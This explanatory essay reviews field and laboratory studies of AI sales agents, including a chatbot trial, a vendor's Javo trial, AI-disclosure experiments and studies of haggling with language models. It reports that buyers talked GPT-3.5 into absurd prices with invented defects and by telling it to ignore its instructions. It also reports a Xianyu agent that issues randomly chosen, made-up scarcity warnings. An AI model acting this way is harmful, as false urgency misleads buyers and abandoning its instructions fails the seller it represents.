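The book shoppers in the Princeton experiment paid nothing, so it could show whether an agent steers people's choices but not whether it gets them to spend more. In live shops, customers spend their own money on things they mean to use, and a trial can include tens of thousands of customers or more. But researchers have only the shop's records of who bought, how much they paid, and sometimes whether they returned the goods.

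### Splitting a sales gain in two

A shop can take more money per visitor because more visitors buy or because each buyer spends more. The two combine by multiplication:

revenue per visitor = conversion rate × spending per buyer

If 6 in 100 visitors buy and spend $28 each, revenue per visitor is $1.68. A higher conversion rate means some people bought who would otherwise have left, so the question for them is whether the product was worth its price. Higher spending per buyer suggests that buyers chose more expensive products, added items or paid higher prices, as with the customer who came for a $90 leather bag and bought a $110 fabric one and a sleeve.

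The pre-sale chatbot that Fang and colleagues tested in September and October 2023, in a paper first circulated in 2025 and revised in June 2026, shows how the split works. Their results imply these averages for customers who asked a question before buying:

| | Automatic notice | Chatbot | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per customer | $1.69 | $1.96 | +16.3% | +5% to +28% |
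| Conversion rate | 6.04% | 7.35% | +21.7% | +14% to +30% |
| Spending per buyer | $27.96 | $26.70 | −4.5% | −12% to +3% |

The last row also follows from the first two. Dividing 1.163 by 1.217 gives 0.956, so the average buyer spent about 4% less, and the whole gain in sales came from extra buyers.

That small fall could be chance, because only 3,076 people in the trial bought anything. The confidence interval (calculated here from the published standard errors) includes both a drop of a tenth and a small rise, but it makes a large rise in spending per buyer unlikely. The platform held prices fixed, so buyers could have spent more only by choosing different or additional products.

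The averages also describe two different sets of buyers. Out of every 10,000 customers, about 604 bought after the automatic notice and 735 with the chatbot. If 604 of those 735 bought what they would have bought anyway, the 131 extra buyers spent about $21 each, and the average fell only because these extra buyers chose cheaper things. But if the extra buyers spent just $15 each, the other 604 must have spent an average of about $1.30 more than they would have without the chatbot. So the average can fall even if the chatbot led some people who were going to buy anyway to spend more.

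By contrast, spending per buyer was higher when a chatbot answered customers and passed unresolved questions to human staff than when staff worked alone. The combination's 11.5% gain in sales came from 4.8% more buyers and 6.4% more spending per buyer, but either increase could be due to chance.

### Better answers or stronger persuasion

The split doesn't show whether the extra buyers got a useful answer or a good sales pitch. Conversion rate and spending per buyer can be the same whether a chatbot confirms that a charger fits a customer's phone or talks the customer into a charger they don't need.

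Chat transcripts would help distinguish these cases, but the platform withheld them from Fang and colleagues for confidentiality and privacy reasons. Nobody outside the company can check whether the chatbot mostly answered questions about voltage and delivery times or mostly praised the goods.

Conversion was 1% lower with the chatbot than with human staff, a difference well within chance, though the interval runs from 8% lower to 6% higher. Combined with the main comparison, this result implies that human staff raised conversion by about 23% over the automatic notice, practically the same increase as with the chatbot. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting an answer at all, whether from a chatbot or a person. But human staff persuade as well as inform, so the similar results don't show which of the two the chatbot was doing.

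A trial of AI-written product descriptions on the same platform gives a stronger hint that information matters. Nearly half of the products that the platform sells itself had little or no descriptive text. In the English-language part of the trial, adding AI text raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, but by only 0.03% for those with longer descriptions. If the text had worked mainly by being polished and enticing, it should have helped both groups.

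The difference between those two figures just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty). The conversion rate rose by 2.4% for products with short descriptions and 1.6% for the others, which is no clear difference. A description also can't respond to a customer's hesitation, so these results are weaker evidence of how a chatbot persuades.

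Returns and ratings did not clearly worsen in the chatbot trial, but a fair amount of dissatisfaction could have gone undetected. The return rate was 2% higher with the chatbot in relative terms, with an interval from 9% lower to 13% higher. About 18% of the chatbot's buyers would not have bought without it. If the other buyers returned goods at their usual rate, the upper end of that interval would mean that these extra buyers returned goods about 75% more often. Nothing indicates that they did, but the trial was too small to rule it out. The share of favourable ratings rose by 4.5%, which is weak evidence of satisfaction because only 1,008 customers left a rating and the rise could be chance.

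We also don't know how many of the extra purchases would have happened without the chatbot. A customer who gets no answer may buy the same charger the following month or from another shop. For her, the chatbot's answer would change only when or where she buys, and she would gain or lose little. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to measure purchases shifted in time, and their data cover a single platform.

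### Why inexperienced customers responded most

The researchers divided customers by how much they had spent on the platform in the 30 days before the trial. In the chatbot trial, sales rose by 27.8% among those who had spent less than the median and by 6.8% among the rest. That difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it is weaker still when experience is measured by years since registration or recent logins instead of spending. The pattern is much clearer in the platform's other trials. AI-written descriptions raised sales by 5.6% among low spenders but did not raise them among high spenders, and AI-refined search raised sales by 7.5% among low spenders, with no clear effect on high spenders.

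Fang and colleagues prefer the favourable reading, that a good answer or a clear description helps newcomers more because they know less about the platform's products and are worse at searching for them. An experienced customer may already know that a seller's "large" is what she would call a medium.

The same inexperience could make people easier to persuade. A customer who has never bought from the platform has less to check a claim against and may not know that a cheaper version is listed further down. The researchers acknowledge that less experienced buyers may respond more strongly to the content they see. If information drives the effect, inexperienced customers should be at least as happy with their extra purchases as other customers are with theirs, but if persuasion drives it, they should be less happy. Return rates for each group would help to test this, but the paper reports them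 only for all buyers combined.

The chatbot's effect on conversion also looks different in percentages and in people:

| Recent spending | Bought after notice | Bought with chatbot | Relative gain | Extra buyers per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 4.8% | 6.1% | +27% | 1.30 |
| Above the median | 7.8% | 9.1% | +16% | 1.28 |

The chatbot added about 1.3 buyers per 100 customers in both groups. The percentage increase is higher among low spenders because fewer of them buy without help. So the trial does not show that the chatbot persuaded many more inexperienced customers than experienced ones to buy.

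Neither the AI-written descriptions nor the refined search significantly changed how much buyers spent per purchase overall. Low spenders, however, spent 4.1% more per purchase with the descriptions and 5.1% more with the search, while high spenders' spending hardly changed. Low spenders may have found the better product they were looking for, or bought a more expensive one than they needed. Neither tool is a sales agent, and there was no significant difference of this kind in the chatbot trial.

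The platform had a stake in all of these results, and three of the five researchers worked for it, Kaifu Zhang as an employee during the project and Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan as consultants. The other two, Dante Donati and Miklos Sarvary, declare no conflict of interest. The company also chose which uses of AI to test and which data to release. However, the paper reports that AI-written titles for Google advertisements reduced clicks by 10%, which makes selective reporting somewhat less likely. The random assignment, published standard errors and comparison with human staff make the chatbot's effect on sales fairly credible. The effect may be a different size with today's far more capable models or in shops that already answer customers' questions.

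### A vendor's trial of its own agent

The chatbot figures cover only people who asked a question. A shop owner would also want to know how an agent affects sales across all visitors, most of whom never open a chat. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports such a trial of Javo, a sales agent from AISO Boost, the company Tannenbaum founded and runs. The company made Javo by further training Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 4.6 million commercial conversations.

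The trial ran on 100 shopping, travel and service websites from 1 May to 30 September 2026 and covered 14.8 million visitors. A computer assigned each visitor to one of these:

- no agent (2.6 million visitors);
- Javo (5.6 million);
- an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with the same chat window, product data and tools (5.7 million);
- the site's own chat staff, on the 20 sites that had them (0.9 million).

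| Comparison | Outcome | Reported change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo against no agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| Javo against no agent | Conversion rate | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| Javo against GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Javo against GPT-5.2 | Conversion among engaged visitors | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Javo against human staff | Conversion among engaged visitors | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

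Much of the design is good. The revenue comparisons use the intention-to-treat effect, so they include the roughly 92% of visitors who never sent a message. The comparison of engaged visitors between the two AI agents is also fair in principle, because people saw the same window and greeting and decided whether to write before either model had produced a word. Applying the revenue split to the first two rows gives 1.100 ÷ 1.080 = 1.019, or about 2% more per buyer, so this gain too would come mostly from extra buyers. (The split is rough, since the revenue figure covers 85 sites and the conversion figure all 100.)

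If Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.941). The paper doesn't compare GPT-5.2 with no agent directly. An annoying or unhelpful chatbot could lower sales, and both intervals are wide enough that GPT-5.2's true effect might be close to zero. Still, it would be surprising if a capable model with access to a shop's catalogue did worse than no agent, and the paper should discuss this implied result.

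The gain of 16.9% is hard to explain, and the paper had forecast only 1% to 4% for this comparison. Visitors who never wrote saw the same thing whichever model was in use, so the entire difference must come from the 8% who did write. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 8% of these engaged visitors and 2.2% of all visitors would buy, which would make engaged visitors responsible for about 29% of orders. Raising their orders by 21.6% would lift the total by about 6%. A 16.9% gain would also require engaged buyers to spend about 30% more per order with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Such an increase would matter to anyone worried about buyers, but the paper's tables contain no order values.

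The visitor counts raise another doubt. The trial was designed to send equal numbers of visitors to the two AI agents, but the reported message counts and engagement rates imply about 5.60 million for Javo and 5.70 million for GPT-5.2. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7,000, and this one is about 100,000. Tannenbaum dropped some sessions at two sites where a consent banner had duplicated events, but these exclusions could explain the gap only if they removed nearly all the Javo visitors at two sites of average size and left the GPT-5.2 visitors in place. Such an imbalance is a standard warning of a problem with assignment or logging, which can bias every comparison that depends on them.

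Other details make the paper's account of its own rules look unreliable. Javo was to count as no worse than human staff if the interval for the difference stayed above a limit fixed in advance. That limit is −10% in the design but −7% in the results, though Javo passes either way because the lower end of its interval is −5.0%. An appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan", but the section on conflicts of interest says that the paper claims no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval. The paper also averages the revenue gain across sites in two different ways and reports the same estimate and interval for both, which is unlikely when sites differ in size and results.

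The finding that Javo matched human staff has a further weakness. Among engaged visitors, 11.26% bought with Javo and 11.20% with staff, but the two sets of visitors may not have been alike. The chat windows looked different and greeted people differently, and only 5.8% of visitors in the staff group sent a message, compared with about 8% of those offered Javo across all sites. Comparing everyone assigned to each group would avoid this problem. The study design includes that comparison, but the paper's text and tables do not give the result.

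AI that performs as well as people in a shop's chat window may not match them at other kinds of persuasion. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. They suggest that people may feel less bound by promises made to an AI. Answering a shopper's question is also easier than getting a reluctant person to pay.

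The trial's figures, taken at face value, are mildly reassuring for buyers. They returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent, and complaints were slightly rarer with Javo. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and pressure tactics in 0.01%. The company had instructed and filtered Javo to prevent false urgency and invented discounts, so these results may not apply to agents without such limits. A low rate of false claims also does not show that people bought products that suited them, since the Princeton chatbots steered shoppers with very little false praise.

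The study provides little evidence about how Javo sells. Javo asked about visitors' needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and proposed a concrete next step in 88%, compared with 68%. Asking about needs could improve the match between buyer and product, while pressing for a next step could increase sales without improving the match. Nobody randomised these habits, and Tannenbaum (2026) concedes in the follow-up paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, that the trial does not identify the mechanism. That paper also describes a test with five invented shopping scenarios and no human buyers. Telling a model to act as a sales representative made it propose a next step in all five scenarios instead of two, but it made a clear and correct product choice in three of the five with or without that instruction.

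The field trial in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* is "company-affiliated", as the abstract says, although the text calls it "independent". Until someone outside the company has checked the data, the +10.0% result is a vendor's claim about its own product and shouldn't be averaged with other trials' results or used to forecast an agent's effect on a shop's customers. The design is still worth copying, because researchers could answer several questions at once by randomly assigning visitors to no agent, one of two agents, or human staff.

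### Telling buyers that the agent is an AI

Both AI agents in the Javo trial introduced themselves as AI, so the results include any effect of that disclosure. The trial can't measure this effect separately because it had no group that dealt with an AI agent without being told it was AI.

The best-known measurement is older than today's language models. *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A random draw decided whether a chatbot or a human worker called each customer, and whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot. According to RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans*, some customers were never told, while others were told at the start, after the conversation or after they had bought something.

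Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the same bots identified themselves before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended calls sooner, and the researchers conclude that these customers saw the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

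Luo and colleagues describe it as fortunate that later disclosure softens the drop in sales, but it is fortunate for the seller. If four in five customers would decline once they know that a bot is calling, then telling them only after they have agreed withholds information they would have acted on. The sales figures don't show whether they would have been right to decline, since someone who hangs up on a bot may avoid an unnecessary purchase or miss a good offer.

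That drop of four-fifths is a poor guide to current AI shop assistants. The calls were highly structured and reached people who had not asked for them, whereas visitors to an online shop open the chat themselves, usually with a question. The drop was also smaller among customers with prior experience of AI, which a great many people have now, but in 2019 few had held a useful conversation with a machine.

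A newer field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied a voice chatbot's calls to 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. But the calls offered drivers work rather than selling them something, and the chatbot was probably not a language model. The gap between this 11% and the earlier 80% may therefore reflect the purpose of the calls as much as any change in attitudes to AI.

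Researchers could test the effect of disclosure directly in today's shops by telling a random half of customers, before the conversation starts, that the language-model agent is an AI, and then recording what both halves buy. Even if sales clearly fell, the test would not show which of the lost purchases customers were better off without.

### Company figures that compare chat users with everyone else

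Most publicly available figures on sales agents come from companies, which often compare customers who used the agent with customers who did not, as Amazon's 60% figure for Rufus appears to do. Keen shoppers are more likely to chat with the agent, which distorts the comparison. We can use the two large trials to estimate by how much.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, 6.04% of customers who asked a question and got only the automatic notice made a purchase, compared with 7.35% of those who got the chatbot. About 82 of every 100 buyers who had the chatbot's help would therefore have bought without it. A company that credited the chatbot with all 100 sales would overstate its effect more than fivefold.

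The Javo trial can show what happens when a company compares chat users with other visitors. Take 10,000 visitors to a site with the agent and apply Tannenbaum's planning assumptions:

1. Of the 800 visitors who chat, 8% buy, which is 64 people.
2. In total, 2.2% of visitors buy, which is 220 people. The other 9,200 visitors therefore account for 156 buyers, or 1.7%.
3. Chat users are 4.7 times as likely to buy as the rest, so the company could announce that its agent raises conversion by 370%.
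4. The trial's randomised comparison gives a gain of 8.0% across all visitors. Without the agent there would have been 204 buyers, so the agent added 16.
5. If all 16 were chat users, 48 of the 64 would have bought anyway. The agent raised conversion among chat users by a third.

Going from 48 to 64 depends on the vendor's uncertain estimate, but the comparison in step 3 would be misleading regardless of the true effect.

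Figures derived from randomised trials can also be inflated. Tannenbaum divides the 10.0% gain in revenue by the 8.07% of visitors who engaged and gets a gain of 123.9% for those visitors. He labels this an illustration, not a causal effect. The warning is necessary because the division assumes that engaged visitors would otherwise have spent the same as the average visitor. If they would have spent three times as much, the same extra revenue would be a gain of about 41%.

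Comparing users with non-users can even hide the fact that an agent drives customers away. If the agent in the worked example had put off 8 of the 48 chat users who were going to buy, the remaining 40 would be 5% of chat users, still about three times the rate among everyone else. The company could then truthfully report that people who talk to its agent are far more likely to buy.

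## Measuring the price people pay when they bargain with a language model

A sales agent can persuade a customer to buy a more expensive product even when prices are fixed, but an agent that haggles can also charge the customer more for the same product. According to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce, most online purchases still have fixed prices, but people do bargain online, for example through eBay offers, Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist.

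### The bargaining range and the seller's share

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle will take no less than $60 for it, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price between these two reservation prices leaves both sides better off than no deal. The gap between them, here $40, is the bargaining range, and the seller's share is the part of it that the price gives to the seller:

seller's share = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

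At a price of $85, the seller's share is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%, and the buyer's surplus is $15. At $80, the seller's share is 50% and the buyer's surplus is $20.

Researchers can use the share to compare haggling over a bicycle with haggling over a car, but calculating it requires both the buyer's and the seller's limits. In a laboratory, researchers can set the limits themselves, for instance by paying each buyer $100 minus the price they agree to. In a real market, neither side has a reason to reveal its limit, so field studies usually measure the discount from the asking price instead. The discount is a poor substitute because it depends on how much the seller raised the asking price to leave room for haggling. If the seller added 20%, a buyer who gets 15% off still pays 2% more than the price before the increase.

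The seller's share also leaves out the talks that fail. Suppose 90% of buyers reach a deal with one agent, at $85, and 70% reach a deal with another, at $80. If a buyer who leaves without the bicycle has a surplus of zero, the average surplus is:

- 0.9 × $15 = $13.50 with the first agent;
- 0.7 × $20 = $14 with the second.

The second agent's price is $5 lower, but the average buyer gains only 50 cents from it, because more buyers end up with nothing. If its deal rate slipped to 65%, the average surplus would be $13, and buyers would do better with the more expensive agent. (Counting a failed deal as zero is too harsh if the buyer can easily find a similar bicycle elsewhere.)

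The average price among completed deals can even fall when buyers become worse off. Suppose ten buyers would each pay up to $100. Five haggle well and pay $70, while the other five pay $90, so the average price is $80 and the average surplus is $20. The seller then switches to an agent that concedes less. The good hagglers still pay $70, but the agent never goes below $105 for the others, so they leave. The average price among completed deals falls to $70, and the average surplus across all ten buyers falls to $15.

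### Haggling over a car with GPT-3.5

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), an early study of people bargaining with a language model, shows how much the outcome can vary between buyers. The researchers invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to buy an imaginary used car from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of that time. Both sides had the information that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. The researchers had the model open at $45,000 and instructed it to negotiate hard and maximise the price. They asked participants to pay as little as possible.

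About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal. In about 20%, the participant broke off the conversation, and in the rest both sides agreed not to trade. The average negotiated price was about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a quarter of participants didn't get below $30,000, the middle of the price range, while about one in ten got below $10,000. One person got the car for free, and another, who had taken part in a pre-test, got the model to pay them to take it.

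Buyers got the lowest prices mostly because the model accepted false claims. It gave discounts for defects the buyer had made up and admitted to mistakes it had not made. Some people told it to ignore its instructions.

The $10,000 and $50,000 figures were the prices of similar cars, not the two sides' limits. If they had been limits, the average price would have given the seller 29% of the bargaining range. The model had no minimum price, only a general instruction to maximise the price, so it could have accepted any offer. The paper also mentions no payment that depended on the price, so agreeing to $35,000 cost a participant nothing. About 40% of negotiations ended without a deal, but the paper describes the prices as those of all participants, so some may be offers that nobody accepted.

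Schneider and colleagues had no group that bargained with a human seller, so their study can't show whether a person would have held out for more than $21,700. Its clearest result is that people bargaining with the same seller for the same car ended up with prices tens of thousands of dollars apart, whereas a fixed price would have been the same for everyone.

### Better wording and better arithmetic

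Two later studies had agents built specifically for selling, and both compared the agent with a weaker version of itself.

For *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model*, a HICSS-58 conference paper, Vahidov and Carbonneau (2025) built a prototype agent that negotiated phone plans with human participants. One version used a language model to write its offers and the other did not. The researchers expected the language model to help because they assumed such models show emotional intelligence with people. According to the abstract, the language-model version reached agreements at better prices, presumably better for the phone company, since the agent acts for it.

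The abstract doesn't give the number of participants, the size of the price difference or the share of talks that failed. If the fluent version reached fewer agreements, buyers could have lost more or less than one would estimate from the prices alone. The comparison is still useful for testing whether adding a language model to a negotiating program changes the price, though it doesn't show whether either version gets more out of buyers than a human salesperson would.

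The other agent works on Xianyu, one of China's largest second-hand marketplaces. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, describe how Alibaba built it for private sellers, who often reply too late or haggle badly. It handles each message from a buyer in steps:

1. A price extractor works out what the buyer is offering, including offers such as "How about a 20% discount?"
2. A language model chooses a move, such as making a counteroffer or refusing to go lower, after considering what the buyer might do next.
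3. If the move needs a price, a formula draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price.
4. The agent picks a sales tactic at random, and the language model writes the reply.

The tactics include jokes, comparisons with other products, and a warning that the item may soon sell out or rise in price. Because the tactic is chosen at random, the agent can give this warning when nobody else has asked about the item, which from a private seller would be a made-up deadline.

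The complete agent reached a deal in 69.3% of conversations, compared with 55.3% for a basic version. The Alibaba team measured prices by how far they were above the seller's minimum, as a percentage of the gap between that minimum and the asking price. This figure rose from 4.8% with the basic version to 15.4% with the complete agent. For a bicycle with an asking price of $100 and a minimum of $60, the price would rise from about $62 to about $66. The paper says that a higher figure means a better deal for the buyer, but under its own formula a higher figure means a higher price. If the formula is right, the complete agent sold for more, though still close to the seller's minimum.

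Most of the improvement came from the price extractor, which keeps track of the numbers. Adding it alone to the basic version raised the deal rate to 68.2% and the price measure to 14.9%. Adding only the sales tactics raised them to 59.6% and 9.6%.

Kong and colleagues say that thousands of sellers have tried the agent, but we can learn little from their results about what buyers lost or gained. They didn't compare the agent with sellers who typed their own replies. GPT-4o, another language model, judged whether each conversation ended in a deal and at what price. It is unclear from the paper whether the buyers were people, and the paper doesn't report the buyers' limits or how satisfied they were.

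Another experiment on Xianyu puts the AI on the buyer's side. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registers a plan for 100 participants to contact 2,000 real sellers. They would haggle unaided, with information from an AI, with messages written by the AI, or with AI messages that they could edit. The registration reports no results. The experiment could show how much an AI assistant saves buyers, but it does not test a shop's agent bargaining against them. One of its main measures counts bargaining as successful whenever the seller proposes a lower price, even if nobody buys.

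### GPT-5.4 against paid participants

Unlike the other studies, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a much newer model, real money and a group of people who bargained with each other, but it didn't involve a product. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over how to divide 100 points, either with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They played ten rounds, and the researchers paid them 40 yen per point for one round drawn at random.

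The first player proposed a division of the points. If the second player refused it, she made a counteroffer, but each point was then worth 60% of its original value to the first player and 40% to the second. If the first player refused the counteroffer, he made a final offer, with points now worth 36% and 16% of their original value. If the second player refused that offer, both got nothing.

Two players who cared only about their own points would agree immediately on a very unequal split. In the last step, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, because the second would take anything over nothing. One step earlier, the second player would have to offer him 60 points for him to accept. That would leave her 40 points, worth 16 after the delay. So the first player could open by offering her 16 points and keep 84. Real people refuse such offers even when refusing leaves them worse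 off, and hardly anyone in Osaka made one.

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, with the model's points possibly going to another participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 points | 38.2 points | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.4's usual opening offer | – | 40 points | 40 points |
| People who accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

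The first player's position is a little like that of a seller who names a price. GPT-5.4 kept 60 points for itself in 253 of its 260 opening offers, and people who opened against another person kept 58.3 on average, so the model demanded about as much as a human would. But its instructions covered only the rules of the game. A shop would tell its agent to maximise profit, and that agent might demand more.

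People offered the model slightly less than they offered each other, by 3.5 points. They were no more likely to refuse an unequal offer from it than from a person.

In the third group, part of the model's earnings could go to another participant. The researchers only hinted at this, by telling participants that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. The hint was enough to make people accept almost every unequal offer. The finding matters for shopping because a sales agent always bargains on someone's behalf. A buyer who pictures the private seller behind an agent on Xianyu may accept a worse price than she would from a machine that represented no one. It is unclear whether she would feel the same about an agent selling for a phone company.

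Bargaining failed in 11 of the 130 rounds between two people and in 5 of the 260 rounds that the second group played with GPT-5.4. An average over completed deals would not show this difference. But each group had only 26 people, who each played ten rounds, so a few stubborn individuals could account for much of it.

GPT-5.4 refused 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of those cases it made a counteroffer that would have left it with less than the offer it had refused. Human players often made the same mistake, and a buyer couldn't profit from it because the delay cost both sides.

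### Whether language models extract more than human sellers

The best support for the claim that people pay more when they bargain with a language model comes from *Haggling with a Bot*, a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang that Fu and colleagues summarise. People playing retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models playing suppliers. Under most conditions, the outcomes resembled those of earlier negotiations between people, but the models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Persuasive conversation can't explain those higher prices, because the two sides couldn't converse. The result may not apply to shoppers, who don't buy stock to resell.

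A model might also get a higher price because buyers don't push back. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people imagined negotiating a purchase. They adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm than when they faced a person, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. This differs from the Osaka result, where people were tougher on the model, perhaps because they already knew what the points they were bargaining over were worth. A buyer who doesn't know the going rate for a used bicycle could easily mistake an agent's asking price for that rate. However, the purchases were hypothetical, and the algorithms were not necessarily language models.

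The price a language model negotiates also depends on its instructions, so no single figure describes how hard language models bargain. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles by having a ChatGPT-based buyer negotiate with human suppliers in three experiments. The buyer won larger discounts under competitive instructions, but suppliers trusted it more and were more satisfied when its instructions were collaborative.

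Other studies give people and models the same bargaining task but don't make them face each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people played in their own groups. The language models made cautious proposals that the other side usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often, and the total gains were about the same. *LLM Rationalis?* found nearly the opposite behavior in its four models, which fixed on prices at the extremes of the bargaining range and adapted less than people did. The two studies used different tasks and models, and neither shows what a model would get from a human buyer.

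Bargaining between two models is an even weaker guide to what people would pay. According to *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), some of the tactics that won low prices in its experiments would probably stall against a person. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market in which agents traded employees' belongings, and to most of the negotiations in an MIT competition, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), though a smaller part of the competition included human bargainers. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the evidence mixed on whether findings carry over between human and AI negotiators.

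No study appears to have had people spend their own money bargaining with either a current language model or a human seller over an item whose worth to them was known. Fu and colleagues note that few experiments have had people bargain with agents built on language models at all. This is the central gap in the evidence on what sales agents cost buyers. Businesses already use such agents. The fashion retailer ASOS, for example, has used a haggling bot called Nibble with its customers. A company that runs such a bot could record every offer and every failed negotiation, but it would still have to find out what buyers would have been willing to pay.

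### Whether buyers can exploit them

The opposite claim, that people can talk these agents into absurd prices, rests mainly on Schneider and colleagues, who tested a model from 2023 with participants who had no money at stake. The Osaka participants had a financial reason to exploit GPT-5.4, but they could only make, accept or refuse offers, so they couldn't try to lower the price by claiming that the bicycle was rusty. Recent models are probably harder to manipulate than GPT-3.5, but none of these experiments tests this.

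A shop can use ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to check every price before the agent offers or accepts it. Buyers then can't lower the minimum by inventing defects, because the model doesn't control it. If a bad price slips through, the business may refuse to honour it, as the car dealer did with its chatbot's buy-back offer. Buyers could still gain by bargaining the agent down to its minimum every time, and the Xianyu figures suggest that some agents don't resist this very well.

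Both claims could also be true of the same agent. In the bicycle example, where the limits are $60 and $100, a human seller might charge everyone $85. A language model might charge nine out of ten buyers $90, while the tenth knows how to get the price down to $60. The average price would be $87, only $2 more than the human seller's, but nine buyers would pay $5 more and the tenth would save $25.

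## What contests and markets between AI negotiators show about prices

Few experiments have had people haggle with a language model for real money, but researchers have run many thousands of negotiations in which one model bargains with another. These negotiations are quick and cost little to run, and the researchers usually set both reservation prices, so they can calculate the seller's share exactly. However, a sales agent that keeps getting high prices from AI buyers may not get high prices from people.

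Applying these results to people who bargain for themselves requires showing that they accept, refuse and walk away at about the same prices as AI buyers do. The results apply fairly directly to someone who sends her own agent to haggle, because she pays whatever it agrees to. The important question for her is whether a better agent would have got her a lower price.

### Whether AI buyers settle where people do

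One useful check is a house sale that researchers gave both to people and to language models. The seller would take no less than $225,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and each limit was private. *LLM Rationalis?* compares the prices people agreed on with those from 100 negotiations for each of four OpenAI models, with the same model playing both sides:

| Both sides played by | Median price | Seller's share |
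|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Predicting what people would pay from the GPT-4o-mini negotiations would have given a price $5,000 too low. In those negotiations the buyer got the whole bargaining range, while people split it evenly.

The models' prices also responded oddly to changes in the situation. In one variant, the buyer had good alternatives and little time pressure, which should have lowered the price. But pairs of GPT-4.1-nano agents settled at $235,000, the most the buyer would pay, while pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents stayed at $225,000. A researcher's choice of model could therefore change the result.

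Sellers running on three of the models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. This mistake would probably help a human buyer too, since a person can use the information as easily as an AI can. But the AI buyers bargained harder than people did. Their offers centred on $225,000 with every model, while human buyers' offers centred on about $230,000. A sales agent that got only $225,000 from an AI buyer might therefore have got more from a person.

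### Warm and dominant agents in the MIT competition

In the MIT competition, led by Michelle Vaccaro, people wrote plain-language instructions for AI negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models that gave the whole range to the buyer in the house sale. After a preliminary round, 197 agents reached the final, where each bargained with every other agent, once in each role, over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a used chair. An early version of the paper reports 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the published paper, puts the number of negotiations at over 180,000.

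The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (pressing one's own interests). Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, but they earned less per completed deal than colder agents, at least in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached but were more likely to reach no deal.

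A seller can therefore gain from a warm agent without buyers losing. In an invented example, a warm agent closes 90% of its deals and gets 45% of the bargaining range in each, while a cold one closes 70% and gets 50%. Counting failed deals as zero, the seller averages 40.5% of the range with the warm agent and 35% with the cold one. Buyers average 49.5% with the warm agent and 35% with the cold one. They gain more than the seller because more deals close and they also get a larger share of each.

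The competition can't show that warmth itself produced these results, because nobody assigned it at random. People who write considerate instructions may also write more careful ones. Deliberately bad entries also make coldness look worse than it is. One entry's only instruction was to "be the worst negotiator possible", and it scored zero for both warmth and dominance.

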